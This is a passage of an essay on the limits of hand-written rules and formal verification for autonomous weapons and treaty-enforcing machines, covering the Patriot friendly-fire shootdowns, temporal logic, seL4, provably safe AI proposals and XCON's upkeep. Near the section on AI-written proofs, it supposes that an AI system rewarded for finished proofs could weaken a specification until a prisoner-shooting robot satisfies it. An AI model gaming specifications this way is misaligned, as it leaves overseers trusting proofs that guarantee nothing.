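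This is the right comparison for an army deciding whether to use a robot for a particular task, since no army has ever been free of mistakes. But an average can hide how many mistakes happen at once. A thousand soldiers make different mistakes, and some will hesitate where others shoot, while a thousand robots with the same rule base will all make the same mistake in the same situation. If the rule on white cloth fails at night, it fails for every robot along the front. Arkin describes a robot soldier as restricted only in the sense that a human soldier is, because both act in support of a mission that someone has given them. But human soldiers can also notice that the mission no longer makes sense, and nobody has managed to write rules that give a robot that ability.

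### Seven hundred flights by rule

The best evidence that large rule bases can work is TacAir-Soar, a program that researchers built in the 1990s to fly simulated military aircraft using more than 5,000 hand-written rules. Jones, Laird and colleagues (1999) report in *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* that it could carry out most of the missions that American forces fly in fixed-wing aircraft, coordinate with people and other simulated aircraft, and accept new orders in flight.

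TacAir-Soar's largest test was Synthetic Theater of War 1997, a continuous 48-hour military training exercise. It flew all the American fixed-wing aircraft, about 700 flights. An earlier version had already competed well against expert human pilots in restricted simulated combat.

The program broke a mission into goals and those goals into smaller ones. To stop an enemy aircraft, for example, a pilot has to get within range, then aim the radar and fire. At each moment, the program used only the rules that matched its current goal and situation, so it did not need a rule for every combination of circumstances. New combinations of familiar circumstances therefore caused little trouble, which suggests that hand-written rules do not fail merely because a million combinations are possible.

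TacAir-Soar also counts against a strong reading of Dreyfus. The Air Force instructors could not describe how they looked at their instruments, yet programmers wrote down enough of what pilots know to produce believable flying. One reason is that the program did not need the instructors' unspoken skill, because the simulator gave it altitudes, speeds and radar contacts as data.

The simulator also helped by fixing in its code which types of aircraft existed and what they could do, so no unknown type could turn up. Military doctrine supplied a standard set of missions and a standard vocabulary for orders. If a simulated flight went wrong, nobody died, and the programmers could find and correct the faulty rule and fly again. The exercise tested whether the program behaved realistically enough for people to train with, not whether it could tell a hostile aircraft from an airliner with a broken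 radio.

### Two friendly aircraft

MacIntosh describes a setting that should be almost as simple, in which a weapon defends an aircraft carrier by shooting down whatever appears on radar. It gives priority to large, fast, nearby objects that do not identify themselves as civilian. He argues that nothing needs to be over a carrier, so "anything there is an enemy", but the carrier's own aircraft are an obvious exception. They return fast and get very close, sometimes with damaged equipment.

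Something very similar happened on land during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot batteries, which combine a radar with missiles that shoot down other missiles, were protecting coalition forces. According to MIT Technology Review, their computers classify the objects on the radar and show them to the crew as icons. They also send aircraft a coded challenge, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. In March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. In April another Patriot missile killed the pilot of an American Navy F/A-18 Hornet.

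According to the summary report of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the American defence secretary, the Patriot system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the other as a ballistic missile. The Patriots in Iraq were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles.

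The computer took the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile. The British board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found that the rules for this classification were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world. An aircraft descending quickly towards the battery without answering the identification challenge fitted the description. The board thought the rules should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. It listed the rules as a contributory cause, along with the battery crew's training and the failure of the Tornado's transponder.

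United States Central Command blamed the transponder. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, its investigators found that the crew had fired "in perceived self-defense" and in accordance with existing procedures and rules of engagement. This finding should worry a government that hopes to prevent accidents with good rules, because following the rules led the crew to kill two allies.

Philip Coyle, who had directed weapons testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the system needed much more restrictive rules of engagement if it could not tell an aeroplane from a missile. The coalition controlled the skies, so almost any aircraft over Iraq had to be American or British. That control was public knowledge and relevant to every decision the batteries made, but the classification rules took no account of it.

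According to the Defense Science Board, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at the areas the Patriots were defending, so there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Even if the rules had mistaken only one flight in 4,500 for a missile, about half of all alarms would have been false. The roughly 60 Patriot batteries had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft and fired wrongly twice, which is a tiny rate of error. They also engaged all nine ballistic missiles and almost certainly destroyed them all. On these figures, though, two of their 11 targets were friendly.

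This case was partly foreseen. The Board notes that the identification system had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and wonders why no one had fixed it. The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) recalls doubts about the Patriot's reliability from long before the war. People knew that a friendly aircraft might fail to answer. They were familiar with each of the other conditions too, but had not worked out what would happen when a silent aircraft also flew like a missile, towards a battery with poor communications and a crew trained to trust the software.

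A program that enforces a treaty would depend on classifications of this kind. "Retaliate only if attacked" is a peaceful rule as long as the machine can recognise an attack. Britain and the United States were allies, so the loss of the Tornado led to an inquiry. If the aircraft had belonged to a nervous rival with a similar rule, the rival's machines might have correctly classified the Patriot's missile as an attack and retaliated.

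TacAir-Soar's programmers knew the world their rules would run in because other programmers had built it, but the Patriot's designers had to guess. They wrote largely automatic procedures for a war with heavy missile attacks, in which people would have had no time to check each target. In Iraq there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft, and the Board recommended giving operators more control. That would have helped only if the operators had information that the software lacked. According to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), the Patriot crew had about 60 seconds to decide what was coming towards them, and the computer had already classified it as a missile.

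## What formal specification and proof can guarantee

A proof could have shown that the Patriot's software applied its classification rules exactly as the programmers wrote them. The battery would still have fired at the Tornado, because the aircraft fitted the rules. Verification means proving that a program, or a model of it, satisfies its specification. It is the strongest guarantee anyone can give about software, but it is only part of ensuring that a machine does what people want.

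### From a wish to a machine

Suppose an army wants a robot that spares people who surrender. Engineers turn this wish into a specification. They then describe the robot's controller and its surroundings in a simplified mathematical model, write code that behaves like the model, and run the code on a machine.

| Link | In the robot | Can a proof cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wish to specification | "Spare people who surrender" becomes a formula about a signal named "surrendering" | No |
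| Specification to model | The modelled controller obeys the formula | Yes |
| Model to code | The program behaves as the model does | Yes, with much more work |
| Code to machine | The chips run the program, and the gun fires only when the program tells it to | Only in part |

The model also contains assumptions about the world, such as how fast a vehicle can brake. A proof shows what follows from these assumptions, but it does not show that they are true.

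Proof is still attractive because testing can't establish that a very rare failure will not happen. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put the risk of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving. They think people would accept self-driving cars only if the risk were a thousand times lower. Demonstrating that on the road would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and changing one line of the planning software would mean starting again. Robot soldiers could not be tested for that long in real wars.

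### The surrender rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with terms such as "always" and "eventually". In it, the rule "always, if a unit is surrendering, do not fire" becomes

always (surrendering → not fire),

where the arrow means "if the left side is true, so is the right".

Suppose the controller follows one instruction at every moment: "if there is an order to attack and the unit is not surrendering, fire." Its two inputs can combine in four ways, and it fires only when there is an order and "surrendering" is false. Checking these four cases completely proves that the controller never fires while "surrendering" is true, however long the robot runs. Software called a model checker does the same for much larger controllers by working through every state they can reach. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) mentions a project that applied this method to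 an autonomous aircraft whose plans involved ethical decisions.

In the proof, "surrendering" is only the name of a signal that is either true or false, and the proof would be equally valid if the signal had another name. In the robot, the signal comes from camera software, and the software imagined earlier missed 5 of every 100 real surrenders. The robot could shoot those five people without violating the formula. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* describes constraints like Arkin's as a way to guarantee that robots always obey the laws of war, but such a guarantee applies only to the signals.

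The engineers could write a formula about whether the person is surrendering instead of about the signal. To prove it, they would have to assume that the signal is true whenever somebody is surrendering. They could test the camera software against human judgement, but this would only estimate how often the assumption holds. The surrender rule also has endless exceptions.

The formula also permits a robot that never fires. An army that wanted the robot to return fire might add "always, if a unit attacks, eventually fire at it". No program can satisfy both formulas if a unit attacks and then shows a white flag for the rest of the battle. Software can find such contradictions before anyone builds the robot, which is an advantage over rules written in English, but it cannot determine which rule should take priority.

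Two machines could also provably obey "retaliate only if attacked" and still go to war after a single false alarm.

### What no checker can decide

A government facing an armed rival would want to know whether the rival's program will ever launch a surprise attack, but no tool can determine this correctly for every program. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Under the theorem, if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

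No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program will ever attack. Given any checker, a hostile engineer could write a program that feeds its own code to the checker, then attacks if the result is "never attacks" and does nothing if the result is "attacks". Either result is wrong for that program.

This theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about particular programs, such as the one-line controller above. Strictly speaking, it applies only to computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so a checker could in principle try them all, but even 100 bytes of memory have about 10²⁴⁰ possible states.

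*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) applies a related result to robots. In its example, an engineer who may be a saboteur delivers software to control a railway switch, along with the source code. A robot guard should detain her if the software could ever send a train towards workers on the track, and release her otherwise. There is a right answer and the guard has all the information, but no algorithm can find it for every program she might deliver. This is true even if she guarantees that her software always finishes quickly.

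They conclude that autonomous weapons cannot always act morally. That follows only for a weapon that has to judge arbitrary software, and they concede that such cases may be rare and contrived. They also worry that a government could excuse a war crime as a mathematically unavoidable error. This would be a bad excuse, because the fault in that particular weapon might have been easy to find.

Englert and colleagues oppose building such weapons, but recommend requiring any manufacturer to supply a specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. Checking a proof is routine even when finding it is extremely hard, so the guard could detain anyone whose software arrived without a valid one. Honest engineers who failed to find a proof would be detained too, but a saboteur could not get past the guard with software that violated the specification.

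Two governments whose machines read each other's programs could use the same arrangement, with each machine supplying a proof that it will cooperate and the other checking it. FairBot, which relies on Löb's theorem, has to search for that proof itself. A much simpler machine could check a proof supplied by its opponent.

An armed drone's position changes continuously, while its software switches between modes such as patrolling, pursuing and returning to base. Engineers want to know whether the drone can ever reach a forbidden state, such as being across a border. For general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, this reachability question is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer it correctly in every case.

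Engineers can restrict the model so that an algorithm can always determine whether the system could reach a given state. In a timed automaton, for example, the only continuous quantities are clocks that all run at the same speed. Such a model can represent "return to base after 30 seconds without a signal" but not the effect of wind on a drone. Engineers can also overestimate where the drone could go. A drone that never exceeds 50 metres per second cannot be more than 3 kilometres away after a minute, whatever its software does. If the border is 4 kilometres away, the drone cannot cross it in that time. If the border is 2 kilometres away, the estimate cannot rule out a crossing, and the engineers need a better model.

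### A safe distance between cars

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, at the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed one of the best examples of a wish that engineers can specify. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, begins with the common-sense rule that a driver should not hit the car in front.

To turn this into mathematics, they consider the worst case they are willing to allow for. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model assumes it can. The rear car keeps accelerating during its reaction time, then brakes at least at some minimum rate until it stops. The smallest safe gap is

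d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ (2b) − w² ÷ (2B),

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v is the rear car's speed, w is the front car's speed, and ρ is the rear car's reaction time. The rear car accelerates by at most a while reacting and then brakes by at least b. The front car brakes by at most B.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour). The rear car accelerates at 3 metres per second squared (a) during its 1-second reaction time, then brakes at 4 (b), while the front car brakes at 8 (B). The rear car covers 20 + 1.5 = 21.5 metres before it brakes and reaches 23 metres per second. It then needs 23² ÷ 8 = 66.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20² ÷ 16 = 25 metres, so the safe gap is 21.5 + 66.1 − 25 = 62.6 metres.

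The proof that a car following this rule never hits the one in front is by induction. The car starts at a safe distance. Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the car must brake as the model requires, and the formula ensures that it either restores a safe gap or stops in time. The car is then safe again, so the same argument applies to every later dangerous moment.

This depends on the four assumed numbers. The table shows what happens when one of them is wrong and the car keeps the 62.6-metre gap.

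| What really happens | Gap the car needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everything is as assumed | 62.6 m | It stops just in time |
| The front car brakes at 10 instead of 8 | 67.6 m | It hits the front car at 23 km/h |
| The rear car brakes at only 3 instead of 4 | 84.7 m | It hits the front car at 41 km/h |
| The rear car takes 2 seconds to react instead of 1 | 105.5 m | It hits the front car at 67 km/h |

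The rear car cannot know how good the front car's brakes are. If it assumed that the front car might stop instantly, the safe gap would grow to about 88 metres. With cars 4.5 metres long, a lane could then carry only about 780 cars an hour, compared with about 1,070 at the shorter gap. Mathematics cannot determine how much traffic a society should give up for safety. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the braking limits used in the calculation, because these limits determine what drivers may assume about each other.

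Even the rule "do not hit the car in front" needed amendments. If the front car rolls backwards down a hill into the one behind, most people would blame the front car's driver, so the full model has separate definitions for cars that approach each other. The model is designed only to stop a car from causing accidents, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it.

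Later work has extended the proof. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) translates the model's duties into deontic logic, which has symbols for what is obligatory and what is permitted, but deliberately leaves out traffic law in general. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves that cars following the model along a lane do not collide, using a theorem prover for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete choices. It then generates code to which the proof also applies. In simulation, monitors compare the cars' behaviour with the model. On a real car, such a monitor could detect that the car in front was braking harder than the model allows, but the gap might already be too short to avoid a collision.

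Rival states could agree on a similar distance rule for their patrol ships or aircraft. Distance and speed are much easier to measure than surrender, so a specification would lose little of what both sides wanted. But while most drivers want to avoid a crash, a pilot who wants to intimidate the other side may break the model's assumptions on purpose.

### What seL4 proves and what it assumes

The best-known proof about a complete piece of working software concerns seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the hardware and stops programs from interfering with one another, and a microkernel does as little else as possible. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the kernel's code does only what its specification allows.

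| | Size or labour |
|---|---|
| Code in the C programming language | 8,700 lines |
| Most abstract specification | 4,900 lines, about 4 months of one person's work |
| Design and programming of the kernel | 2.2 person-years |
| Proof | 200,000 lines |
| Labour on the proof | About 20 person-years: 11 on seL4 itself and 9 on tools and methods |

An abstract specification describes what each operation does, and a more detailed one describes how. The team proved that the detailed version behaves as the abstract one allows, and that the C code behaves as the detailed version allows. Earlier use and testing had uncovered 16 defects in the code, and the proof uncovered another 144.

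According to the seL4 project's website, nobody since 2009 has found a case in which the verified code departs from its specification. But the project has found small defects in every kind of code that the proofs don't cover. Heiser (2026) recounts in *seL4* that in 2021 the American military research agency DARPA invited hackers at a conference to take over a drone protected by seL4, and none succeeded.

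The project also publishes what it takes for granted. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these assumptions:

- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of assembly code, written directly in the processor's own instructions, are correct. (This figure is for one family of chips.)
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code load the kernel correctly.
- The chip's caches and address tables work properly and do not affect the kernel's behaviour.
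- People have correctly listed all the conditions the kernel must meet when it uses memory. The proof software cannot check that this list is complete.
- Devices such as network cards do not overwrite the kernel's memory.
- The proof that secrets do not leak applies only to the channels in the model, which exclude timing.

For some chips, further proofs connect the C code to the instructions that the processor runs, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. The proofs do not cover the chip itself or timing attacks like those that threaten the sealed chips in Schlegel and Sun's proposal.

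If a negotiating machine ran on such a kernel and an enemy took control of its radio software, the kernel could stop that software from altering the bargaining program. But it would not stop the bargaining program from making a disastrous offer. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not show that the specification describes what users expect. Heiser adds that nobody can prove this completely, because expectations are informal.

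Size is another obstacle because, according to Heiser, the labour of verification grows with the square of the specification's length. On that basis, a specification ten times as long as seL4's would take about 1,100 person-years, compared with 11 for seL4. If engineers could split it into ten equal, independent parts, the total would be only 110. But the rules of war are hard to split this way, since whether a robot may fire at a hospital can depend on who is inside, what they are doing and whether anyone has warned them.

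### Preferences and treaties as incomplete contracts

A complete contingent contract, a term *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) uses in discussing AI, would state what each party must do in every possible circumstance. Real contracts never come close, so people have long dealt with agreements that leave things out. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare these contracts to the goals that designers give AI systems. A reward function, which scores an AI system's results, is also an incomplete attempt to write down what somebody wants.

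Suppose a government tells its negotiating machine to get as much land as possible, but forgets to mention water. The rival offers five extra hectares in exchange for a well that the government values as highly as 30 hectares. The machine accepts because its score rises by 5, but the government loses the equivalent of 25 hectares. A correct proof that the machine always maximises its score would only confirm that it will accept such deals.

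Employees rarely make this kind of mistake, even though their contracts leave out far more than water. They know what employers usually want, and courts and customs fill many of the remaining gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research into AI systems that could interpret an incomplete instruction using outside sources like these, as people do.

Treaties have similar gaps. Suppose two states agree to keep soldiers at least 10 kilometres from their border, and an earthquake destroys a town 3 kilometres from it. If one state sends soldiers to dig out survivors, diplomats on the other side will probably understand that this is not an invasion. A machine that enforces the written rule exactly will treat the rescue as a breach. The states could add an exception for disasters, but either could then disguise an invasion as a rescue.

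Companies can leave contracts incomplete partly because a court will settle what they failed to foresee. Hostile states have no such court, so a gap in a treaty is more dangerous. A machine that could interpret a treaty sensibly would help, but its rival would also have to trust its interpretation, and specifying what counts as sensible is no easier than specifying what counts as surrendering.

### Proposals for provably safe AI

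Some researchers want to apply proof to AI systems far more capable than today's. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that the only way to guarantee safe control is to build such systems so that they provably satisfy human requirements. The AI itself could remain impossible to understand, but it would have to prove that each action it recommended was safe, and a simple, trusted program would check the proof before anyone took the action.

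*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches to AI safety with three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would have to show that their systems were safe, as makers of other safety-critical equipment already do.

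In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes a standard that doesn't require certainty. He would ban artificial general intelligence without at least a numerical limit on its risk, much as the law bans drugs whose makers have no such figure. He also describes a small demonstration in which a neural network learned to add numbers, an automated tool turned what it had learned into ordinary code, and a proof showed that the code adds any numbers correctly. This is encouraging for learned policies because it replaces an unreadable network with a program that people can verify. But a similar proof for bargaining would need a definition of a correct response to an ultimatum, and nobody has one comparable to the agreed definition of correct addition.

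Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, makes five objections to these proposals:

1. Proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers verified software for the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this did not prove that it would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software.
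2. The most serious dangers are too complicated to model. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and this was close to the limit of what anyone could do. Predicting what a new virus would do to a human body is vastly harder.
3. Even a perfect model needs accurate data about the starting conditions. A map of about a millionth of a human brain took years and filled 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes.
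4. AI may help with writing proofs, but there is little evidence that it will soon solve the problems of modelling and specification. By the time it could, the dangers would already be here.
5. A valid proof does not show that the machine in front of a buyer is the one the proof describes. Somebody would have to keep inspecting the machine.

The second objection is weaker than it looks because, as a commenter on Dickson's post points out, the proposals include much narrower aims, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. Engineers could prove this without simulating a human body. However, the proof would cover only the listed pathogens, so it would have the same weakness as hand-written rules, which fail in cases their writers left out.

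Omohundro replied in the comments on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design systems so that proofs are possible. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Rice's theorem makes the project hopeless, but it does not answer another commenter's objection. Engineers can prove that a program will never run two motors in opposite directions at once, but it is much harder to prove that a series of apparently harmless messages from the program will never trigger an unknown fault in somebody else's database. Such a proof would need a description of all the systems the program could affect.

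Omohundro also suggests sensors that provably send nothing unless they detect a specified situation, which rival states might use to enforce treaties. Such a sensor would help Country 2, which wanted to prove that its army was strong without revealing its vulnerable spot. It could report that the army had at least 500 working tanks but not where they were. Dickson's fifth objection is strongest here, because each side would suspect that the other had built a different sensor from the one in the proof. If inspectors took the sensor apart to check, they would have to be sure that nobody altered it when putting it back together.

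The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to build verified software but argues that this cannot replace other work on AI safety, partly because a developer who built only verified tools could not compete with makers of general AI. This view seems about right for robots that negotiate. Proof could make the robots much harder to hack and show that they follow an agreed protocol, but this would not show that the protocol leads to peace.

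### AI systems that write proofs

Labour has been the main obstacle to using proofs more widely, and AI is now reducing it quickly. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, built a system that writes proofs about seL4. It works as follows:

1. Isabelle, the proof software that the seL4 project uses, displays what remains to be proved.
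2. A small language model, trained on existing proofs, suggests several possible next steps.
3. Isabelle tries each step, and other software repairs some of those that fail.
4. Further tools search for counterexamples and discard any line of attack that would require proving something false.
5. The system continues from the most promising position. If it gets stuck, it tries an older automatic prover.

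The system proved up to 77.6 per cent of the theorems in a test set drawn from seL4. An earlier language model trained for the same task had proved 88 of 1,077, or about 8 per cent. When human experts worked with the new system, it reduced their proof-writing effort by an average of 79.8 per cent.

General-purpose models did badly without this support. In a test by He and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 both failed to prove a theorem that experts prove in three steps, partly because they misused seL4's specialised methods. These models date from late 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so this failure is weak evidence of what current models can do alone.

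People can use an AI system's proofs without trusting the system, because the proof checker Isabelle rejects any step that does not follow. A government could even accept a proof written by its rival's AI, provided it checked the proof with its own copy of Isabelle and read the specification carefully.

Automation reduces the work of proving that code meets its specification. If the saving of 79.8 per cent applied to all 11 person-years of work on seL4's own proof, about 2.2 would remain, but that is probably too optimistic. In the tests, He and colleagues gave the system each theorem to prove, while the original team also had to work out which theorems it needed, including more than 150 facts that must remain true whatever the kernel does. Making proofs easier to produce also does not make the camera software better at recognising surrender.

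AI systems can also draft specifications, but then a valid proof may guarantee very little. For example, "always, if a unit is surrendering, do not fire" is true of any program that never sets "surrendering" to true, even one that fires on surrendering units. Isabelle would accept a proof of this, and only someone who understood what the army wanted would notice the problem.

When a proof fails, someone has to decide whether the code or the specification is wrong. In the first stage of the seL4 proof, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the detailed one. About half corrected real mistakes, and the rest made the proof easier. An AI system rewarded only for finished proofs could keep changing the specification to make the proof easier, weakening the surrender rule until a robot that shot prisoners satisfied it.

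## What it costs to keep a set of rules working

A rule that an army has written and verified may be wrong a year later. When the enemy changes its uniforms, the army buys a new camera, or diplomats amend the treaty, somebody has to find every rule the change affects. Otherwise, the rules gradually go out of date.

Some of the best records of this work concern XCON, an expert system, or rule-based program that makes decisions a human specialist would otherwise make. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built the first version, called R1, for the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital let customers choose among hundreds of components, so orders often lacked an essential part or included parts that did not work together. XCON corrected each order and produced diagrams showing where each part went.

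### Where the work comes from

The knowledge first has to come from experts. McDermott recounts in *The Formative Years* that he began with two manuals and several days of explanation from an engineer. After about three months he had 250 rules, which could configure simple orders. He guessed that this was half of what the program needed, but five months later it had 750, because the special situations had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

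Experts supplied most of the additional rules by looking at the program's mistakes. An expert who saw a bad layout would explain what was wrong with it and remember related cases, so one mistake usually led to several new rules. This is a good way to collect knowledge when a mistake causes a little extra work in a factory, but programmers of a machine that guards a border would have to find its mistakes in simulations.

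Rules also interfere with each other. Suppose a machine that enforces a treaty has the rules "if the rival reports an accident, take no military action for 24 hours" and "if troops cross the border, send reinforcements within an hour". Each rule is sensible, but they conflict if the rival reports that one of its patrols has crossed the border by accident.

A set of n rules contains n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs that could conflict, so 1,000 rules have 499,500 such pairs and 10,000 rules have 49,995,000, about a hundred times as many. The two rules in most pairs never apply to the same situation, but engineers need a way to find the pairs that do.

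Good modular design greatly reduces the number of pairs of rules engineers have to check. If they divide 10,000 rules into 200 modules of 50, each module has 1,225 internal pairs, for a total of 245,000. If the modules exchange information only through a few defined signals, checking how they affect each other adds 19,900 pairs of modules. The total is about half a per cent of the original 50 million. XCON used a version of this method, grouping its rules by subtask so that a rule about filling a cabinet applied only while the program was filling cabinets. The method helps less when rules in different modules conflict. The rules about accidents and border crossings might well be in different modules, and whoever designed the signals between them would have to anticipate an accidental crossing.

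XCON's programming language also made rules interact in another way. When two rules applied and one had all the other's conditions plus at least one more, the more specific rule took precedence. McDermott relied on this heavily because it let him add a special case without rewriting the general rule. But someone adding a rule could also override an old one they had never read.

After each change, somebody has to check that the program still works. Before Digital put XCON into regular use in 1980, six experts checked its output for 50 recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the others. This took 58 hours in all, or nearly 350 hours of labour if all six attended throughout. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Repeating this review after every change would be too expensive for any company. A computer can rerun old orders overnight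 and list the results that differ, but a person still has to decide whether each difference is a mistake or an intended result of the change.

Much of the upkeep would be necessary even if the programmers never made a mistake, because the world changes. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) cites Digital's estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of XCON's product knowledge changed each year, and reports that some of AT&T's telephone equipment changed almost as fast. The engineers who maintained AT&T's program could not choose when to update it, because customers needed to be able to order a new product as soon as it went on sale. Those who maintained a treaty machine would have even less control, because a rival could change its equipment or tactics specifically to make the rules out of date.

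### An illustrative budget

The figures in this example are invented, except for the rate of change, which is close to Digital's. Suppose a rule base has 10,000 rules, 40 per cent of them change each year, and each change takes four hours, including testing. Upkeep then takes 4,000 × 4 = 16,000 hours a year. If an engineer works 1,800 hours a year, that is work for about nine full-time engineers before anyone adds a new capability.

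A rule base is economically sustainable if it produces more value than this upkeep costs. At 100 euros an hour, the 16,000 hours cost 1.6 million euros. If the program saves its owner 2 million euros a year, it is worth keeping until the average change takes five hours instead of four. A rule base that becomes harder to understand as it grows can therefore become uneconomic even if its answers remain as good as before. Coding agents could offset this by making each change cheaper.

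For a government, 1.6 million euros is very little. If a war would cost 100 billion and the machine reduced the yearly risk of one by a hundredth of a percentage point, the machine would be worth 10 million a year. But nobody could measure such a small reduction. A year without war looks the same whether or not the machine helped, so its upkeep would be easy to cut from a budget.

Delays in repairing rules may matter more than the money spent on repairs. If people take an average of two weeks to notice and repair each of the 4,000 rules that change each year, about 150 rules are out of date at any moment. An outdated rule in a computer factory may mean a missing cable, but on a border it may mean that a machine treats the rival's new rescue helicopter as an attack.

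### XCON at Digital

Building XCON took surprisingly little work. McDermott puts it at less than one person-year up to the end of the trial with 50 orders. But Polit, writing from inside Digital in *R1 And Beyond*, thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

Carnegie Mellon delivered XCON in 1980 to a group made up mostly of Digital engineers without expertise in AI, none of whom knew its programming language. They needed about a year and a lot of help from the university before they could maintain it themselves. When Digital acquired a related program for its sales staff, XCON's maintainers had no time for it, so the company had to train more people. It eventually set up about a year of training for new maintainers, with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

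The rule base kept growing. *The Rule-Based Fortune*, KubeDojo's history of the program, gives the number of rules in late 1983, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives the number after seven years.

| Date | Number of rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | McDermott |
| About a year after delivery in 1980 | 1,000 | Polit |
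| November 1983 | 3,300, plus 5,500 descriptions of components | KubeDojo |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

By 1987 about half of XCON's rules were changing every year, or about 3,100 changes a year and about 12 every working day. Soloway and colleagues considered its performance satisfactory but reported that the program was becoming harder to change.

Digital responded by rewriting it in a new rule-based language called RIME. In the old version, the order in which rules took effect often depended on details of their conditions, so a maintainer could not easily tell what a rule was for. RIME made each rule's purpose explicit. Some rules proposed next steps, others eliminated or chose between them, and others carried out the chosen step. According to Wright and colleagues, Digital also divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise in part of the product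 range. The 1987 paper assesses how much easier the new version could be to maintain, which is weaker evidence than a record of hours saved after years of use.

AT&T tried to avoid some of the trouble by describing its products instead of writing a rule for each decision. On one piece of equipment, for example, two kinds of circuit board share seven slots. The program states that the number of interface boards can be at most 7 minus the number of monitoring boards. Writing a separate if-then rule for each possible number of monitoring boards would take eight rules, and AT&T would have to change all eight if it added a slot. The programming language also detects many contradictions before the program runs. Wright and colleagues report that this made maintenance easier, though they developed the program and so were not neutral judges.

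XCON still appears to have been well worth its upkeep. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* gives an estimated saving of 25 million dollars a year and reports that the program had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with an accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent. In 1989 Virginia Barker and Dennis O'Connor, who both worked at Digital, put the net return from XCON and its related programs at more than 40 million dollars a year. These estimates depend on what Digital would have done without the programs, which nobody can observe, but they could be much too high and XCON would still have been worth maintaining. If each of the 3,100 yearly changes took four hours, as in the invented budget, XCON needed about seven engineers. At 100,000 dollars each, they would have cost 0.7 million dollars a year, less than a thirtieth of the estimated 25 million saved.

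Digital had advantages that a treaty machine would lack. It designed the computers that the rules described, so the information that the people maintaining the rules needed existed somewhere in the company, even if collecting it took months. Each of its tens of thousands of orders also tested the rules. Crises between armed states are much rarer, so a faulty rule in a treaty machine could go unnoticed for years.

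### Cyc and the attempt to write down common sense

XCON needed rules only about Digital's computers. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began a far more ambitious project, Cyc, to write down the everyday knowledge that people take for granted, such as that a person cannot be in two places at once. He hoped that a program with this knowledge could handle situations its programmers had not listed. A machine would need similar knowledge to distinguish a rescue party from an invasion.

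In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. In a 2025 history of the project, Yuxi Liu puts the total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars. An assertion may be a rule or a simple fact, so the number of assertions is not directly comparable with Lenat's number of rules. The labour was nearly six times his estimate, and the work was still unfinished when he died in 2023. That is only about seven minutes of labour and 7 dollars per assertion, so most of the assertions were probably simple facts.

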